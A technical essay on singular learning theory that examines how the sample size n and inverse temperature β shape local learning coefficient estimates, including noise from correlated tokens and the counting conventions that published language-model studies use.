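Suppose that the volume of weights with excess loss below ε is exactly Cε^λ, and ignore noise and localization. The volume with excess loss between ε and ε + dε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1)dε, and the sampler weights it by exp(−nβε). The gamma distribution of nβK that underlies the estimator is therefore exact, and its mean of λ gives

E[K] = λ/(nβ).

Multiplying by nβ gives λ, whatever nβ is. For a pure power law, the choice of n would make no difference.

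The standard deviation of K is √λ/(nβ), so for large λ the samples lie in a narrow band of losses around λ/(nβ). For λ = 100, most samples are within about 10 percent of that value. The table gives λ/(nβ) for the standard choice β = 1/log n.

| n | log n | nβ = n/log n | Average rise in loss if λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 9.2 | 1,090 | 0.092 |
| 10⁵ | 11.5 | 8,690 | 0.012 |
| 10⁶ | 13.8 | 72,400 | 0.0014 |
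| 10⁷ | 16.1 | 620,000 | 0.00016 |
| 10⁸ | 18.4 | 5.4 million | 0.000018 |
| 10⁹ | 20.7 | 48 million | 0.0000021 |

The loss of a real network may follow a power law only when ε is very small, or follow different power laws in different ranges. To see what the estimate means in that case, define

Z(nβ) = ∫ exp(−nβK(w)) φ(w) dw.

The estimate is then exactly −d log Z/d log(nβ), the downward slope of log Z against log(nβ) at the chosen nβ. The coefficient λ is the limit of this slope as nβ goes to infinity. An estimate at a finite nβ describes the loss landscape at heights of about λ/(nβ) above the minimum, and the landscape closer to the minimum can have a different exponent.

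### A model that is slightly wrong

This difference affects how much realizability matters in practice. Let the model be normal with mean w² and variance 1, and let q be normal with mean −c and variance 1, where c is a small positive number. Since w² can't be negative, no weight reproduces q. The best weight is w = 0, and the excess loss is

K(w) = [(w² + c)² − c²]/2 = cw² + w⁴/2.

The curvature at the minimum is 2c. This is positive for any misfit, however small, so the case is regular and λ = 1/2. If c were exactly zero, q would be realizable, only the w⁴ term would remain, and λ would be 1/4.

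The estimate changes much more gradually. Substituting w = v/(nβ)^(1/4) gives

nβK = c√(nβ)·v² + v⁴/2,

so the estimate depends on c and nβ only through c²nβ. When c²nβ is small, the v⁴ term dominates and the estimate is near 1/4. When it is large, the v² term dominates and the estimate is near 1/2. The change is centred on nβ = 1/c², where the estimate is 0.39. The table shows our calculation for c = 0.001, using the population loss.

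| n | c²nβ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| 10⁵ | 0.009 | 0.27 |
| 10⁶ | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 10⁷ | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10⁸ | 5.4 | 0.46 |
| 10⁹ | 48 | 0.49 |

The misfit changes the limit, but at ten thousand data points the estimate is almost the same as if the model were correct. Sampling noise makes the misfit even harder to detect. With a million data points, the sample mean varies by about 0.001, which is as large as c. A fluctuation of one standard deviation either way would give an estimate anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35.

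The same thing can happen when the model can match q exactly. If q had mean +c, the model would match it at w = ±√c, with λ = 1/2 at each point. At small nβ the sampler wouldn't resolve the two minima, and the estimate would again be near 1/4. So an exact match matters less than whether the landscape changes shape below the losses the sampler explores.

Misfit can still matter at usable n. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the best model is c²/2, which here is only 5 × 10⁻⁷ per data point. For c = 0.1 the divergence is 0.005, the change occurs at about n = 650, and the estimate has reached 0.47 by ten thousand data points. Nobody knows the corresponding divergence for a network trained on web text, but it would have to be extremely small for misfit not to matter at usable n.

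### Using more data points than n

In the theory, N equals n, so changing n alters both the losses explored and the noise in the loss function. Treating N and n separately lets us see how much data an estimate needs. The following scaling rules are not a published theorem; we derive them from Watanabe's expressions for the noise.

Write t for nβK. When relatively finite variance holds, so that the noise ξ_N is of ordinary size near the optimum, the earlier formula for the empirical excess loss becomes

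nβK_N = t − √(nβ/N)·√t·ξ_N.

Where t is about 1, the noise relative to the signal is about √(nβ/N). If N = n, this is √β, or 0.27 for a million data points and 0.22 for a billion. This ratio falls slowly because n rises along with N. More data makes the loss function more accurate, but the sampler then explores smaller differences in loss, and resolving them takes almost all of the added accuracy.

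If the user keeps nβ fixed instead, all the extra data goes towards reducing noise. With nβ at 72,400, increasing N from a million to 100 million lowers the relative noise from 0.27 to 0.027.

In the near-circle model, Watanabe's counterexample, the noise is larger near the optimum. Its leading terms are

nβK_N ≈ nβa⁴/2 − nβaξ/√N.

When a is about (nβ)^(−1/4), the signal is of order 1 and the noise is about (nβ)^(3/4)/√N. In the circle model the population loss is completely flat, so there is no signal, and the noise is about nβ/√N for every weight. The table compares the three kinds of noise at nβ = 72,400.

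| Model | Size of the noise | N = 10⁶ | N = 10⁹ | N must be much larger than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively finite variance holds | √(nβ/N) | 0.27 | 0.009 | nβ = 7 × 10⁴ |
| Near-circle | (nβ)^(3/4)/√N | 4.4 | 0.14 | (nβ)^(3/2) = 2 × 10⁷ |
| Circle | nβ/√N | 72 | 2.3 | (nβ)² = 5 × 10⁹ |

With enough data at fixed nβ, the estimate can therefore recover the population exponent even when the variance condition fails. For the near-circle with ξ = 1 and N = n = 10⁶, the estimate was −3.8 using the population optimum and 0.54 using the fitted weight. With N = 10⁹ and the same nβ, the estimates are 0.24 and 0.29, close to the true value of 1/4. The estimate fails in Watanabe's example because nβ grows almost as fast as N. If nβ grew more slowly than N^(2/3), the estimate would converge to 1/4.

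Extra data also helps when the condition holds. In the wide normal model with variance 4, the average estimate from w₀ is too low by 2nβ/N. With nβ held at 1,090, its value for n = 10⁴, reducing this bias to 0.05 takes about 43,000 data points, instead of 2 × 10¹⁷ with N = n. In the model with 100 coordinates, with nβ held at 72,400, increasing N from a million to 100 million lowers the average estimate at the fitted weight from 4.1 to about 0.54. The true value is 0.5.

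Setting n larger than N in the formula increases the relative noise. With 50,000 images and n set to a million, the relative noise is about 1.2 even under the variance condition, so the sampler would be exploring differences in loss that the data set is too small to measure.

These rules suggest testing whether the estimate settles as N increases, with nβ and the sampler's settings held fixed. You can run this test without knowing which row of the table applies, but you need fresh, independent draws from q. For a large network, the constants that multiply these noise terms may also depend on the number of weights. The test can't show what happens at losses below λ/(nβ), because the sampler explores them only if nβ is increased.

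### Why the standard choice is β = 1/log n

The rule β = 1/log n makes the λ/β in the average of nL_n(w) equal to the λ log n in the free energy. For a particular data set, the matching temperature differs slightly from this rule. Watanabe shows that the exact value is

β* ≈ (1/log n)·[1 + U_n/√(2λ log n)],

where U_n is the random variable from the formula for the average loss. The correction depends on λ and on the data, so a user can't calculate it in advance.

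You can estimate the volume exponent without matching the free energy, as long as nβ is large enough to reach the losses of interest and N is large enough to keep the noise small at those losses.

With N = n, the second requirement rules out β = 1. Watanabe's formula for the average training loss of posterior samples implies that the estimate from w₀ would average λ − ν at β = 1, where ν is the singular fluctuation. For a correct regular model, λ and ν are equal, so the average would be zero. Setting β = 1/log n reduces the bias to ν/log n. Using a larger data set also reduces the bias. With β = 1 and N = 100n, the relative noise is 0.1, which is lower than with the standard choice at a million data points.

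So n doesn't have to equal the number of data points when it is chosen only to set nβ. If the estimate is meant to predict the free energy, for instance to work out which of two solutions a Bayesian posterior would favour, n must represent a number of data points.

### Comparing several temperatures

A single estimate can't reveal whether it would change with nβ. The two-temperature estimator, Corollary 3 of Watanabe's 2012 paper, provides a check:

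λ̂ = (E_β₁[nL_n(w)] − E_β₂[nL_n(w)])/(1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

If we divide the numerator and denominator by n, the formula again contains only the products nβ₁ and nβ₂.

With several temperatures, one can plot the average loss against 1/(nβ). A pure power law gives a straight line with slope λ that meets the vertical axis at the minimum loss. A bend means the exponent depends on the loss. In the slightly wrong model with c = 0.001, the single-temperature estimates are 0.376 at the nβ for n = 10⁷ and 0.457 at the nβ for n = 10⁸. The two-temperature formula gives 0.365 for the same pair, less than either estimate, because the excess loss is larger at the smaller nβ and makes up most of the difference between the two average losses.

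As the second temperature approaches the first, the formula becomes Imai's variance estimate. Imai (2019) proves in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* that this estimate converges to λ under Watanabe's assumptions. When w* is fixed, it equals the ordinary estimate minus that estimate's rate of change with log(nβ). In the example at n = 10⁷, the ordinary estimate is 0.376 and Imai's is 0.336, so the ordinary estimate is rising by about 0.04 per unit of log(nβ). One set of samples can therefore reveal a change of exponent if the sampler measures the variance accurately.

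Imai tested the method on a mixture of two normal distributions, using data from a single normal distribution, where λ is 3/4. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, the estimates averaged 0.835 with 50 data points and 0.764 with 1,000. Their standard deviation stayed at about 0.14, because it shrinks only as 1/√(log n). Averaging over 100 independently generated data sets reduced it to 0.013. With real data, such averaging would require many separate samples from q.

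In the simulations, two-temperature estimates were also noisier when the temperatures were close together, because the calculation divides the sampler's random error by the gap between them. At 1,000 data points, increasing β by a tenth gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.89, which is larger than the coefficient itself. Increasing β elevenfold reduced the standard deviation to 0.09.

Watanabe had suggested avoiding a second sampling run by reweighting the first run's samples to the new temperature. In Imai's simulations, the reweighted estimates averaged 1.43 at the smallest gap, almost twice the true value. This is puzzling because, for a small gap, reweighting should nearly reproduce the variance formula, which averaged 0.764 at the same sample size. The reweighted estimates also varied about as much as those from two separate runs, so the problem may lie in the implementation.

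Takio and Suzuki found a similar trade-off for a mixture of two Poisson distributions with 750 data points and a true coefficient of 0.75. They held β₁ at 1/log n and raised β₂:

| Method | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, β₂ = 1.5β₁ | 0.777 | 0.23 |
| Two temperatures, β₂ = 5β₁ | 0.773 | 0.09 |
| Two temperatures, β₂ = 1,000β₁ | 0.808 | 0.08 |
| Imai's variance | 0.754 | 0.13 |
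| Takio and Suzuki's method | 0.758 | 0.07 |

With the largest β₂, the second set of samples should lie very close to the best fit. The formula then almost reduces to the ordinary estimator centred on the fitted weight, which would explain the higher average.

Takio and Suzuki's method, the last in the table, replaces the loss at w* with the training loss of the prediction averaged over the ordinary posterior, at β = 1. It had the smallest spread and was less sensitive to bad samples than Imai's method, which uses the variance. In one run with a true coefficient of 1.25, a sampling failure raised Takio and Suzuki's estimate to 1.59 and Imai's to 4.07. But q was realizable in all of Takio and Suzuki's experiments. For the wide normal with variance σ², we find that their method gives 1/2 + (σ² − 1)/(2 log n), so the error is zero when the model is correct (σ² = 1). With σ² = 4 and a million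 data points, their estimate is 0.61 instead of 0.5, while the ordinary estimate from the fitted weight is exact.

Agreement between temperatures doesn't establish the variance condition, as the near-circle and the circle showed. Changing nβ tests whether the exponent depends on the loss. One has to change N to find out whether the loss function is accurate enough.

### Learning capacity

A related line of work treats the sample size itself as the temperature. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, compare the likelihood factor exp(−NL_N(w)) with the factor exp(−E/T) that physicists use for a system with energy E at temperature T. The sample size N then corresponds to 1/T. The heat capacity, which measures how a system's average energy changes with temperature, corresponds to a "learning capacity",

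C(N) = N² ∂² log Z/∂N²,

where Z is the integral of the likelihood over the prior. For large N it approaches λ, or half the number of weights in a regular model.

In physics, the energy function stays the same when the temperature changes, but adding data points changes the empirical loss. If the loss stayed the same, C would be Imai's variance estimate at β = 1. To account for the change, LaMont and Wiggins replace the derivative with the effect of adding or removing one data point, and the first derivative of −log Z becomes the expected loss on a new point. The learning capacity is then −N² times the rate at which this test loss changes with N. If the test loss is a constant plus λ/N, the capacity is exactly λ.

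Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, estimated this quantity without sampling from a posterior. They trained about 100 networks at each of roughly 15 sample sizes, measured the loss on held-out data, fitted a smooth curve to the losses and differentiated it. At 50,000 images, the capacity of a small convolutional network on MNIST was 231 ± 204, or about 0.5 percent of its number of weights. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, it was 5,805 ± 1,145, or about 2 percent.

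The capacity usually followed an S-shaped curve in log N, rising from a low plateau to a high one. Chen and colleagues interpret the upper plateau as the number of directions in the weights that the data can constrain, and identify it with λ. However, they fitted a sigmoid, which always levels off. A polynomial fit gave similar results, but not every network reached an upper plateau in the range they measured.

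Equating the measured capacity with λ also depends on the model being right. The formula λ/N applies to a prediction averaged over a Bayesian posterior, while Chen and colleagues averaged the losses of separately trained networks. If each trained network is the best fit to its sample, the test loss in the wide normal model exceeds its minimum by σ²/(2N) on average, so the measured capacity is σ²/2. This is the singular fluctuation ν, which is four times λ when σ² = 4. Under the same assumption, the excess test loss in the near-circle model falls only as N^(−2/3), so the capacity is about 0.11N^(1/3) and never levels off.

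A local estimate at varying nβ avoids this problem because it holds the data and the loss function fixed. Learning capacity instead describes how much a network gains from more data, which also depends on noise and on the training method. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that the average loss over the sampled weights no longer corresponds to the test loss once β differs from 1.

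## Does n count tokens, sequences or documents?

In the models so far, a data point was clearly one number, one vector or one image. With text, the user has to decide what counts as a data point. A training set of a million sequences of 1,024 tokens each contains a million data points if n counts sequences, or about a billion if it counts tokens.

### The consistency rule

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The probability of a sequence of T tokens is the product of these predictions, so its log-likelihood is a sum:

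log p(x₁, …, x_T|w) = Σ_t log p(x_t|x₁, …, x_(t−1), w).

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, define the loss by adding up these terms within each sequence and averaging the totals over sequences. They leave out the first token because they assume its probability doesn't depend on the weights. They also point out that one could equally describe the model as predicting the last l tokens of a sequence from the first k, since every split gives the same total.

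The theory needs the total over all the data. In the free energy, exp(−nL_n(w)) has to be the likelihood of the whole data set, so

n × average loss = total negative log-likelihood.

The loss must be averaged over the same units that n counts, so it must be per sequence if n counts sequences and per token if n counts tokens. Switching from per-sequence to per-token loss divides the loss by the sequence length T at every parameter value. This changes the constant in the volume law but not the exponent, so λ stays the same.

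Because documents vary in length, n can count documents only if each document's loss is the sum of its token losses. If a user instead averages the loss within each document and then averages over documents, a 100-token note gets the same weight as a 10,000-token article, and no choice of n recovers the total negative log-likelihood. This averaging also changes the population loss and may change λ.

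Published definitions of n differ. Chen and Murfet count sequences and use the loss per sequence. In their coding theory, Urdshals and colleagues count tokens and use the loss per token, although they also treat a whole context window as one data point. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2025) and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2024) count sequences but average the loss per token. For the Fisher information, however, Wang and colleagues (2024) take a whole string as the data point, on the grounds that a language model is really about sequences.

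### A million sequences of 1,024 tokens

To compare these conventions, we express nβ as the factor that multiplies the average loss per token. We use β = 1/log n throughout the table. In the first row, we assume that the text consists of books of 100,000 tokens each.

| What n counts | n | Loss averaged per | nβ in per-token units | Rise in loss per token if λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10,240 | Document | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 0.0000009 |
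| Sequences | 10⁶ | Sequence | 7.4 × 10⁷ | 0.0000013 |
| Tokens | 1.02 × 10⁹ | Token | 4.9 × 10⁷ | 0.0000020 |
| Sequences | 10⁶ | Token | 7.2 × 10⁴ | 0.0014 |

The first three rows follow the rule and differ only through log n. The sequence and token rows differ by a factor of 20.7/13.8, or 1.5. The last row breaks the rule, and its nβ is lower by a factor of 1,024 than consistent counting by sequences would give. In effect, this raises each sequence's likelihood to the power 1/14,100 instead of 1/13.8.

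For a pure power law the estimate doesn't depend on nβ, so all four rows give λ, even with the mixed count. But with the mixed count the sampler explores losses about a thousand times higher. If the loss per token had the shape of the slightly wrong model from the previous section, with c = 0.001, the estimate would be about 0.31 with the mixed count and 0.49 or 0.50 with the two consistent counts. The localizing term also matters more with the mixed count, because a direction needs about a thousand times as much curvature to add much to the estimate as it does with consistent counting by sequences.

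If a program samples with the loss per sequence but multiplies nβ by a difference in loss per token, the error is much larger. The estimate is too small by a factor of 1,024, so a coefficient of 100 would appear as about 0.1.

The mixed count matches a likelihood in which the model predicts only one token per sequence, at a position chosen at random. A million sequences then supply a million predictions, and their expected loss is the average loss per token. Hoogland and colleagues define a likelihood of this kind because they worry that the ordinary loss reuses overlapping parts of each context. They compared the two losses on a small transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its context. The two losses ranked the checkpoints identically and gave almost the same values, except at the final checkpoint.

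For next-token prediction, the overlap is harmless if one adds up the losses, because their sum is the negative log-likelihood of the sequence. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens changes the likelihood. The mixed count is therefore a legitimate choice of nβ, but it corresponds to a data set with one prediction per sequence, about a thousandth of the predictions available.

### Which logarithm belongs in the free energy?

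If n is the number of sequences and each has T tokens, counting tokens instead changes λ log n to λ log(nT), which adds λ log T. This is constant for a fixed T, so it can be included in the bounded remainder of the asymptotic formula. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer either count.

The constant can be large at realistic sample sizes. For λ = 100 and T = 1,024 it is 693, about half of λ log n for a million sequences. Consider again two solutions whose losses differ by 0.001, now measured per token, and whose coefficients differ by 50. If we count tokens, their leading free energies are equal at about 670,000 tokens. If we count sequences, they are equal at 274 sequences, or about 280,000 tokens. Both calculations follow the consistency rule, so the difference comes entirely from the bounded terms that the leading formula omits.

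The number of tokens also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Wang and colleagues cut the vocabulary of a standard tokenizer from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000, so the same text splits into more tokens. If a billion tokens became 1.5 billion, log n would rise by only 2 percent, so the choice of tokenizer hardly matters if the counting is consistent.

### When dependent tokens add correlated noise

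We can't tell from the consistency rule how accurately the empirical loss estimates the population loss. The theory of dependent data is incomplete, but the leading noise term is easy to analyse.

Suppose first that the model at w₀ gives the correct probability of every next token in every context. After any context, the gradient of the next token's log-probability averages to zero. The gradients for earlier tokens depend only on that context, so they are uncorrelated with the new one. To leading order, the noise adds up as if the tokens were independent, even when each token depends strongly on the ones before it.

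If the model is wrong, its errors can persist through a text. For example, it may give too little probability to legal terms throughout a contract. The gradients for the tokens in that contract then tend to point the same way, so a thousand tokens reduce the noise much less than a thousand independent draws would. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where neighbouring data points had a correlation of 0.9 and the model ignored the previous points. For text, realizability therefore affects the effective number of data points.

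Research on generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, has used both documents and tokens as data points. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) counts each document as one data point because tokens are correlated. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens without assuming they are independent, which gives a far larger sample and tighter bounds. But the token bounds apply to new next tokens drawn in contexts already in the corpus, while the document bounds apply to new documents.

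### Estimating the number of independent units

The variance of the losses shows how much the correlation matters. Let s² be the variance of the loss on single tokens, and let v be the variance, from one sequence to another, of the average loss per token. If tokens were independent, v would be s²/T. In general, a sequence reduces the noise as much as s²/v independent tokens would, so N sequences are worth

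M = N s²/v

independent tokens.

If ρ is the average correlation between two tokens in the same sequence, then v = (s²/T)(1 + (T − 1)ρ), and each sequence is worth T/(1 + (T − 1)ρ) independent tokens. Even a weak correlation matters in a long sequence. Suppose single-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 and sequence averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, which would be 0.09 if the tokens were independent. Each sequence is then worth 100 independent tokens, and a million sequences are worth 10⁸, even though ρ is only about 0.009.

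For the estimator, it's better to apply the formula to differences in loss rather than to raw losses. Some texts are harder to predict than others, which raises v even if the model is perfect, so raw losses can make M look too small. Most of this variation cancels when one subtracts the loss at w* from the loss at a sampled setting, token by token. These differences are the quantity f, up to the choice of centre, and their noise is what affects the estimate. One would compute s² and v from the differences at several sampled settings and check that their ratio is similar across settings.

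M takes the place of N in the noise formula from the previous section. With nβ in per-token units, the relative noise is about √(nβ/M):

| How nβ was set | nβ | Independent tokens, M = 10⁹ | Correlated tokens, M = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences, loss per sequence | 7.4 × 10⁷ | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Tokens, loss per token | 4.9 × 10⁷ | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Sequences, loss per token | 7.2 × 10⁴ | 0.008 | 0.027 |

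When tokens are correlated, the noise under either consistent count is almost as large as the differences in loss that the sampler explores. The relative noise is much smaller under the mixed count, but only because the sampler then explores larger differences.

Correlation doesn't change the population loss, so it gives no reason to change nβ if the aim is to measure the exponent at a particular height above the minimum, but it is a reason to use more text. Hoogland and colleagues varied the size of the sampler's data set from 1,024 to 524,288 contexts for their regression transformer, with nβ fixed, and the estimates soon stopped changing. But they generated those contexts independently, so strongly correlated text might need many more.

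Statisticians have met a related problem in the Bayesian information criterion. *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models* (2021) notes that n "is not well defined" when observations aren't independent, and replaces it with an effective sample size. The effective sample size appears only inside the logarithm, and the criterion keeps the full likelihood. The equivalent here would be to set β to 1/log M, or 1/18.4, and keep n as the actual number of tokens, which gives an nβ of 5.6 × 10⁷. Using M in both places would give 5.4 × 10⁶, which weakens the likelihood about tenfold and breaks the consistency rule.

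A single effective sample size may not suit every weight. *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) describes a result of Delattre, Lavielle and Poursat for data in clusters, such as students within schools. The right count is the number of clusters for effects that vary between clusters, and the total number of observations for effects shared by all clusters. Similarly, in a language model, almost every token may provide information about the weights that encode grammar, but the data may provide information about the weights that encode topic frequencies only once per document.

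### Overlapping windows, duplicates and packed sequences

If text is cut into windows of 1,024 tokens that start every 512 tokens, nearly every token appears in two windows. A billion tokens then produce about two million windows. Treating each window as a new data point counts nearly every token's loss twice and multiplies nβ by 1.9. The second prediction of a token adds little new information, so the relative noise rises by up to 38 percent. The user can avoid this by scoring only the 512 new tokens in each window, or by counting half as many windows in n.

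Duplicated documents have the same effect if every document appears twice. Uneven duplication can be much worse. If the i-th distinct sequence appears r_i times, and the distinct sequences are independent and equally variable, the corpus reduces noise as much as

(Σ r_i)²/Σ r_i²

sequences would without duplicates. Suppose that 1 percent of a million distinct sequences appear 100 times each and the rest appear once. The corpus then contains 1.99 million sequences but is worth only about 39,000, because the repeated ones make up half of it.

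Whether duplicate texts matter depends on whether q is the corpus itself or the source behind it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* points out that one can draw independent samples from a set of very similar items, because independence depends on the sampling method. If q is the corpus, duplicated texts have higher probability, and computing the loss over the whole corpus leaves no sampling noise. If q is the source, extra copies of one text reveal little about what else that source would produce.

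Packing raises the same issue. Many training programs join documents end to end and cut the result into windows of equal length, so a window can contain several short documents or a small part of a long one. A million windows of 1,024 tokens might hold two million articles of 500 tokens or about 10,000 books of 100,000. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* notes that such windows are no longer independent samples from the process that generated the documents. The chain rule still gives each window a valid likelihood, but when a window starts partway through a book, the model predicts its first tokens without the earlier text. The sum of the log-likelihoods of a book's windows is therefore not the log-likelihood of the book.

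With packed data, the variance between windows misses the correlation between windows from the same document. One can correct this by grouping tokens by document. For each document j, let R_j be the sum over its tokens of the difference in loss minus the average difference in the whole corpus. With A tokens in total, the corpus is worth about

M = A² s²/Σ R_j²

independent tokens. This gives M = A if all the tokens are independent. If copies of a document appear in several places, they belong in one group. The program therefore has to keep a record of which document each token came from, which packing often discards.

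## Which n should be used for a language model trained in a single pass?

The consistency rule determines what n counts, but not how large n should be. If researchers train a network repeatedly on 50,000 images, 50,000 is the obvious value, because the network minimizes the average loss on those images and the sampler can use the same ones. A language model that sees each token once has no data set that it trains on repeatedly, so there is no equally obvious value for n.

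### What a single pass changes

Each training step uses new text. If the text arrives in random order, the gradient is on average the gradient of the population loss. Training therefore doesn't minimize any fixed empirical loss, and the weights at a checkpoint are not the fitted weights ŵ of any data set. They depend on the tokens used so far, but they can't fit the sampling noise in text that the researcher draws afterwards.

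The sampler can use such fresh text, as Lau and colleagues did with a validation set and Hoogland and colleagues did with a part of their corpus they had set aside. This avoids the upward error from using the same data to determine both the weights and the estimate, but an estimate measured from w₀ is still biased downward. For a correct regular model, the estimate is on average too low by a fraction nβ/N, where N is the number of independent tokens. With nβ = 20,000 and N = 10 million, that is 0.2 percent.

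If the sampler never repeats a batch, it has no fixed empirical loss to explore. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines its theoretical quantities with the population loss in the exponent, exp(−nβL(w)). In that expression, n only multiplies β and doesn't have to be the size of any data set.

A checkpoint may also not be at a local minimum of the population loss, because checkpoints are often saved while the loss is still falling. How much this matters depends on nβ.

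### Five candidates

The example in the table is a training run of 10 billion tokens, with a checkpoint after 100 million. The first four rows use β = 1/log n. All rows use the loss per token, in nats (the unit based on natural logarithms).

| What n stands for | n | nβ | Average rise in loss if λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training tokens | 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 0.0000023 |
| Tokens seen at the checkpoint | 10⁸ | 5.4 × 10⁶ | 0.00018 |
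| Tokens in the sampler's data set | 10⁷ | 6.2 × 10⁵ | 0.0016 |
| Sequences in one batch | 64 | 15 | 65 |
| Nothing: the user calibrates nβ | – | 20,000, for example | 0.05 |

The number of tokens seen by a checkpoint is the amount of evidence a Bayesian learner would have had at that point. Using the total number of tokens in the run keeps n constant, but it counts data that hasn't yet influenced the early checkpoints. Extending the run would also change n for every earlier checkpoint, even though the checkpoints themselves stay the same.

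The size of the sampler's data set comes closest to Watanabe's derivation, where n is the number of points in the empirical loss. But the researcher chooses that size, so it may be unrelated to training. Batch size has even less statistical meaning, since it usually depends on the available memory. With n set to the batch size and β = 1/log n, increasing the batch from 100 to 200 sequences would raise nβ from 21.7 to 37.7. Hoogland and colleagues found that changing the sampler's batch size for their regression transformer, with nβ held fixed, had almost no effect on the estimates.

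A calibrated nβ doesn't represent a number of data points. It specifies how far above the minimum the sampler should explore.

Using the total number of tokens makes the differences in loss almost impossible to measure. A 32-bit number near 3 changes in steps of about 0.00000024, so the rise of 0.0000023 is about ten steps. Because of sampling noise, we also need about 20,000/δ independent tokens to measure a rise δ to within 1 percent at one sampled setting, even if the model is correct and we score the same tokens at w*. That is about 9 billion tokens for the first row, 110 million for the second and 400,000 for the last.

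Setting n to the batch size of 64 has the opposite problem. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of log 50,000, or 10.8. If the trained model's loss is 3, replacing it with this uniform model would raise the loss by 7.8, which corresponds to an estimate of 120. For the estimate to reach 1,000, the samples would have to predict far worse than chance, so they would no longer describe the neighbourhood of w*.

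Part of the problem is that n in this row is the number of sequences, but the loss is per token. If the sequences have 1,024 tokens each, the batch contains 65,536 tokens. Using that number as n gives an nβ of about 5,900 and a rise of 0.17, which is much more reasonable.

### When the weights are still improving

Suppose that w* lies on the side of a valley, and let G be the difference between its loss and the loss at the bottom. If the sampler explores the whole valley, its samples have an average loss of λ/(nβ) above the bottom. The estimate is then

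λ̂ ≈ λ − nβG.

The estimate becomes negative when the available improvement G exceeds λ/(nβ), shown in the last column of the table. This threshold is 0.0002 nats if n is the number of tokens seen, and 0.05 nats if nβ = 20,000.

Improvements of this size are common. In a small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the test loss fell by 0.34 between step 17,000 and the end of training at step 50,000. The model had trained on about 1.7 billion tokens by step 17,000, so setting nβ to n/log n would make it 82 million. If sampling at that nβ lowered the loss by the full 0.34, the estimate would drop by 28 million, about eight times the number of weights. At the nβ they used, 21.7, it would drop by 7.

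The localizing term also limits the drift. In a direction where the loss has slope g and no curvature, the samples settle at an average distance of nβg/γ downhill, which lowers the estimate by (nβg)²/γ. With a slope of 0.1, γ = 100 and nβ = 21.7, the reduction is only 0.05. But the reduction grows with the square of nβ, so if nβ were in the millions, only the curvature of the loss could stop the drift.

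This helps explain why Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable, positive estimates throughout training, a result they call surprising for weights far from any minimum. They suggest that the estimator may measure the coefficient of a function other than the population loss, one that has a critical point at the current weights.

When estimates turn negative, Lau and colleagues suggest a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a larger γ, though each limits how much the sampler explores. For difficult cases, they generally advise keeping γ between 1 and 10, but they used 100 for their own language model.

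### What researchers have used

Published estimates for language models use values of nβ far smaller than n/log n for the training data. The table gives three settings, all with the loss averaged per token.

| Work | Model | nβ | Sampler's batch | Localization γ | Chains × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Two-layer transformer, 3.4 million weights | β = 1/log 100; n not stated | Not stated | 100 | 20 × 200 |
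| Hoogland and colleagues | Two-layer transformer, about 3 million weights | 21.7 | 100 sequences | 100 | 20 × 200 |
| Urdshals and colleagues | Pythia, 14 million to 6.9 billion weights | 30 | 32 sequences | 300 | 4 × 200, or 4 × 100 from 1 billion weights |

To check that the estimator gives consistent results on language, Lau and colleagues trained ten copies of the model for one pass over about 5 billion tokens. The estimates at the end were very similar. Their training batch contained 100 sequences, and their step size and γ match those of Hoogland and colleagues, so their nβ was probably also 100/log 100 = 21.7. If n were the 5 billion tokens, n/log n would be about ten million times larger.

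Hoogland and colleagues replace n with the batch size for practical reasons. As n grows, the step size has to shrink to keep SGLD stable, and the gradient eventually overwhelms the injected noise. The sampler then needs larger batches and longer chains. They recommend making β as large as the sampler can handle, up to 1/log n, and γ as small as possible without letting the chains escape to better solutions.

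They did not always apply the batch rule. Their regression transformer had a batch size of 1,024, for which the rule gives an nβ of 148, but they used 66.7. That value corresponds to a rescaled temperature of exactly 0.01 in their search over sampler settings, so they seem to have chosen nβ by calibration.

The size of the sampler's data set is less clear. Hoogland and colleagues describe a separate set of 1 million lines of text for the language model, but their list of settings gives 13 million. With 20 chains of 200 steps and 100 sequences per batch, the sampler uses at most 400,000 sequences, or about 410 million tokens. Either data set is large enough at an nβ of 21.7.

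Urdshals and colleagues took the sampler's text from the Pile, a large public corpus. They call 1/log n the only principled choice for β but say it is "too small for stable estimation" in their experiments. This makes sense if n is the batch size, since 32/log 32 is only 9.2, but it is confusing if n is the size of the training set, because n/log n would then be far larger than 30.

Wang and colleagues estimated coefficients for individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions, by letting the sampler change only one head's weights at a time. They treated n, β and γ as hyperparameters and averaged the loss per token. A low nβ does less harm here because one head has a smaller coefficient than the whole model. At an nβ of 21.7, for example, a coefficient of 10 implies a rise in loss of only about 0.5. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee accurate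 values, but they expect to rank the heads correctly.

Baker and colleagues measure a different quantity, called a susceptibility, which describes how the loss associated with one part of a network responds when the data distribution changes slightly. They compute it from a covariance over sampled weights, using batches of 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They note that averaging the loss per token divides the effective inverse temperature by 1,023, the number of predictions in a sequence.

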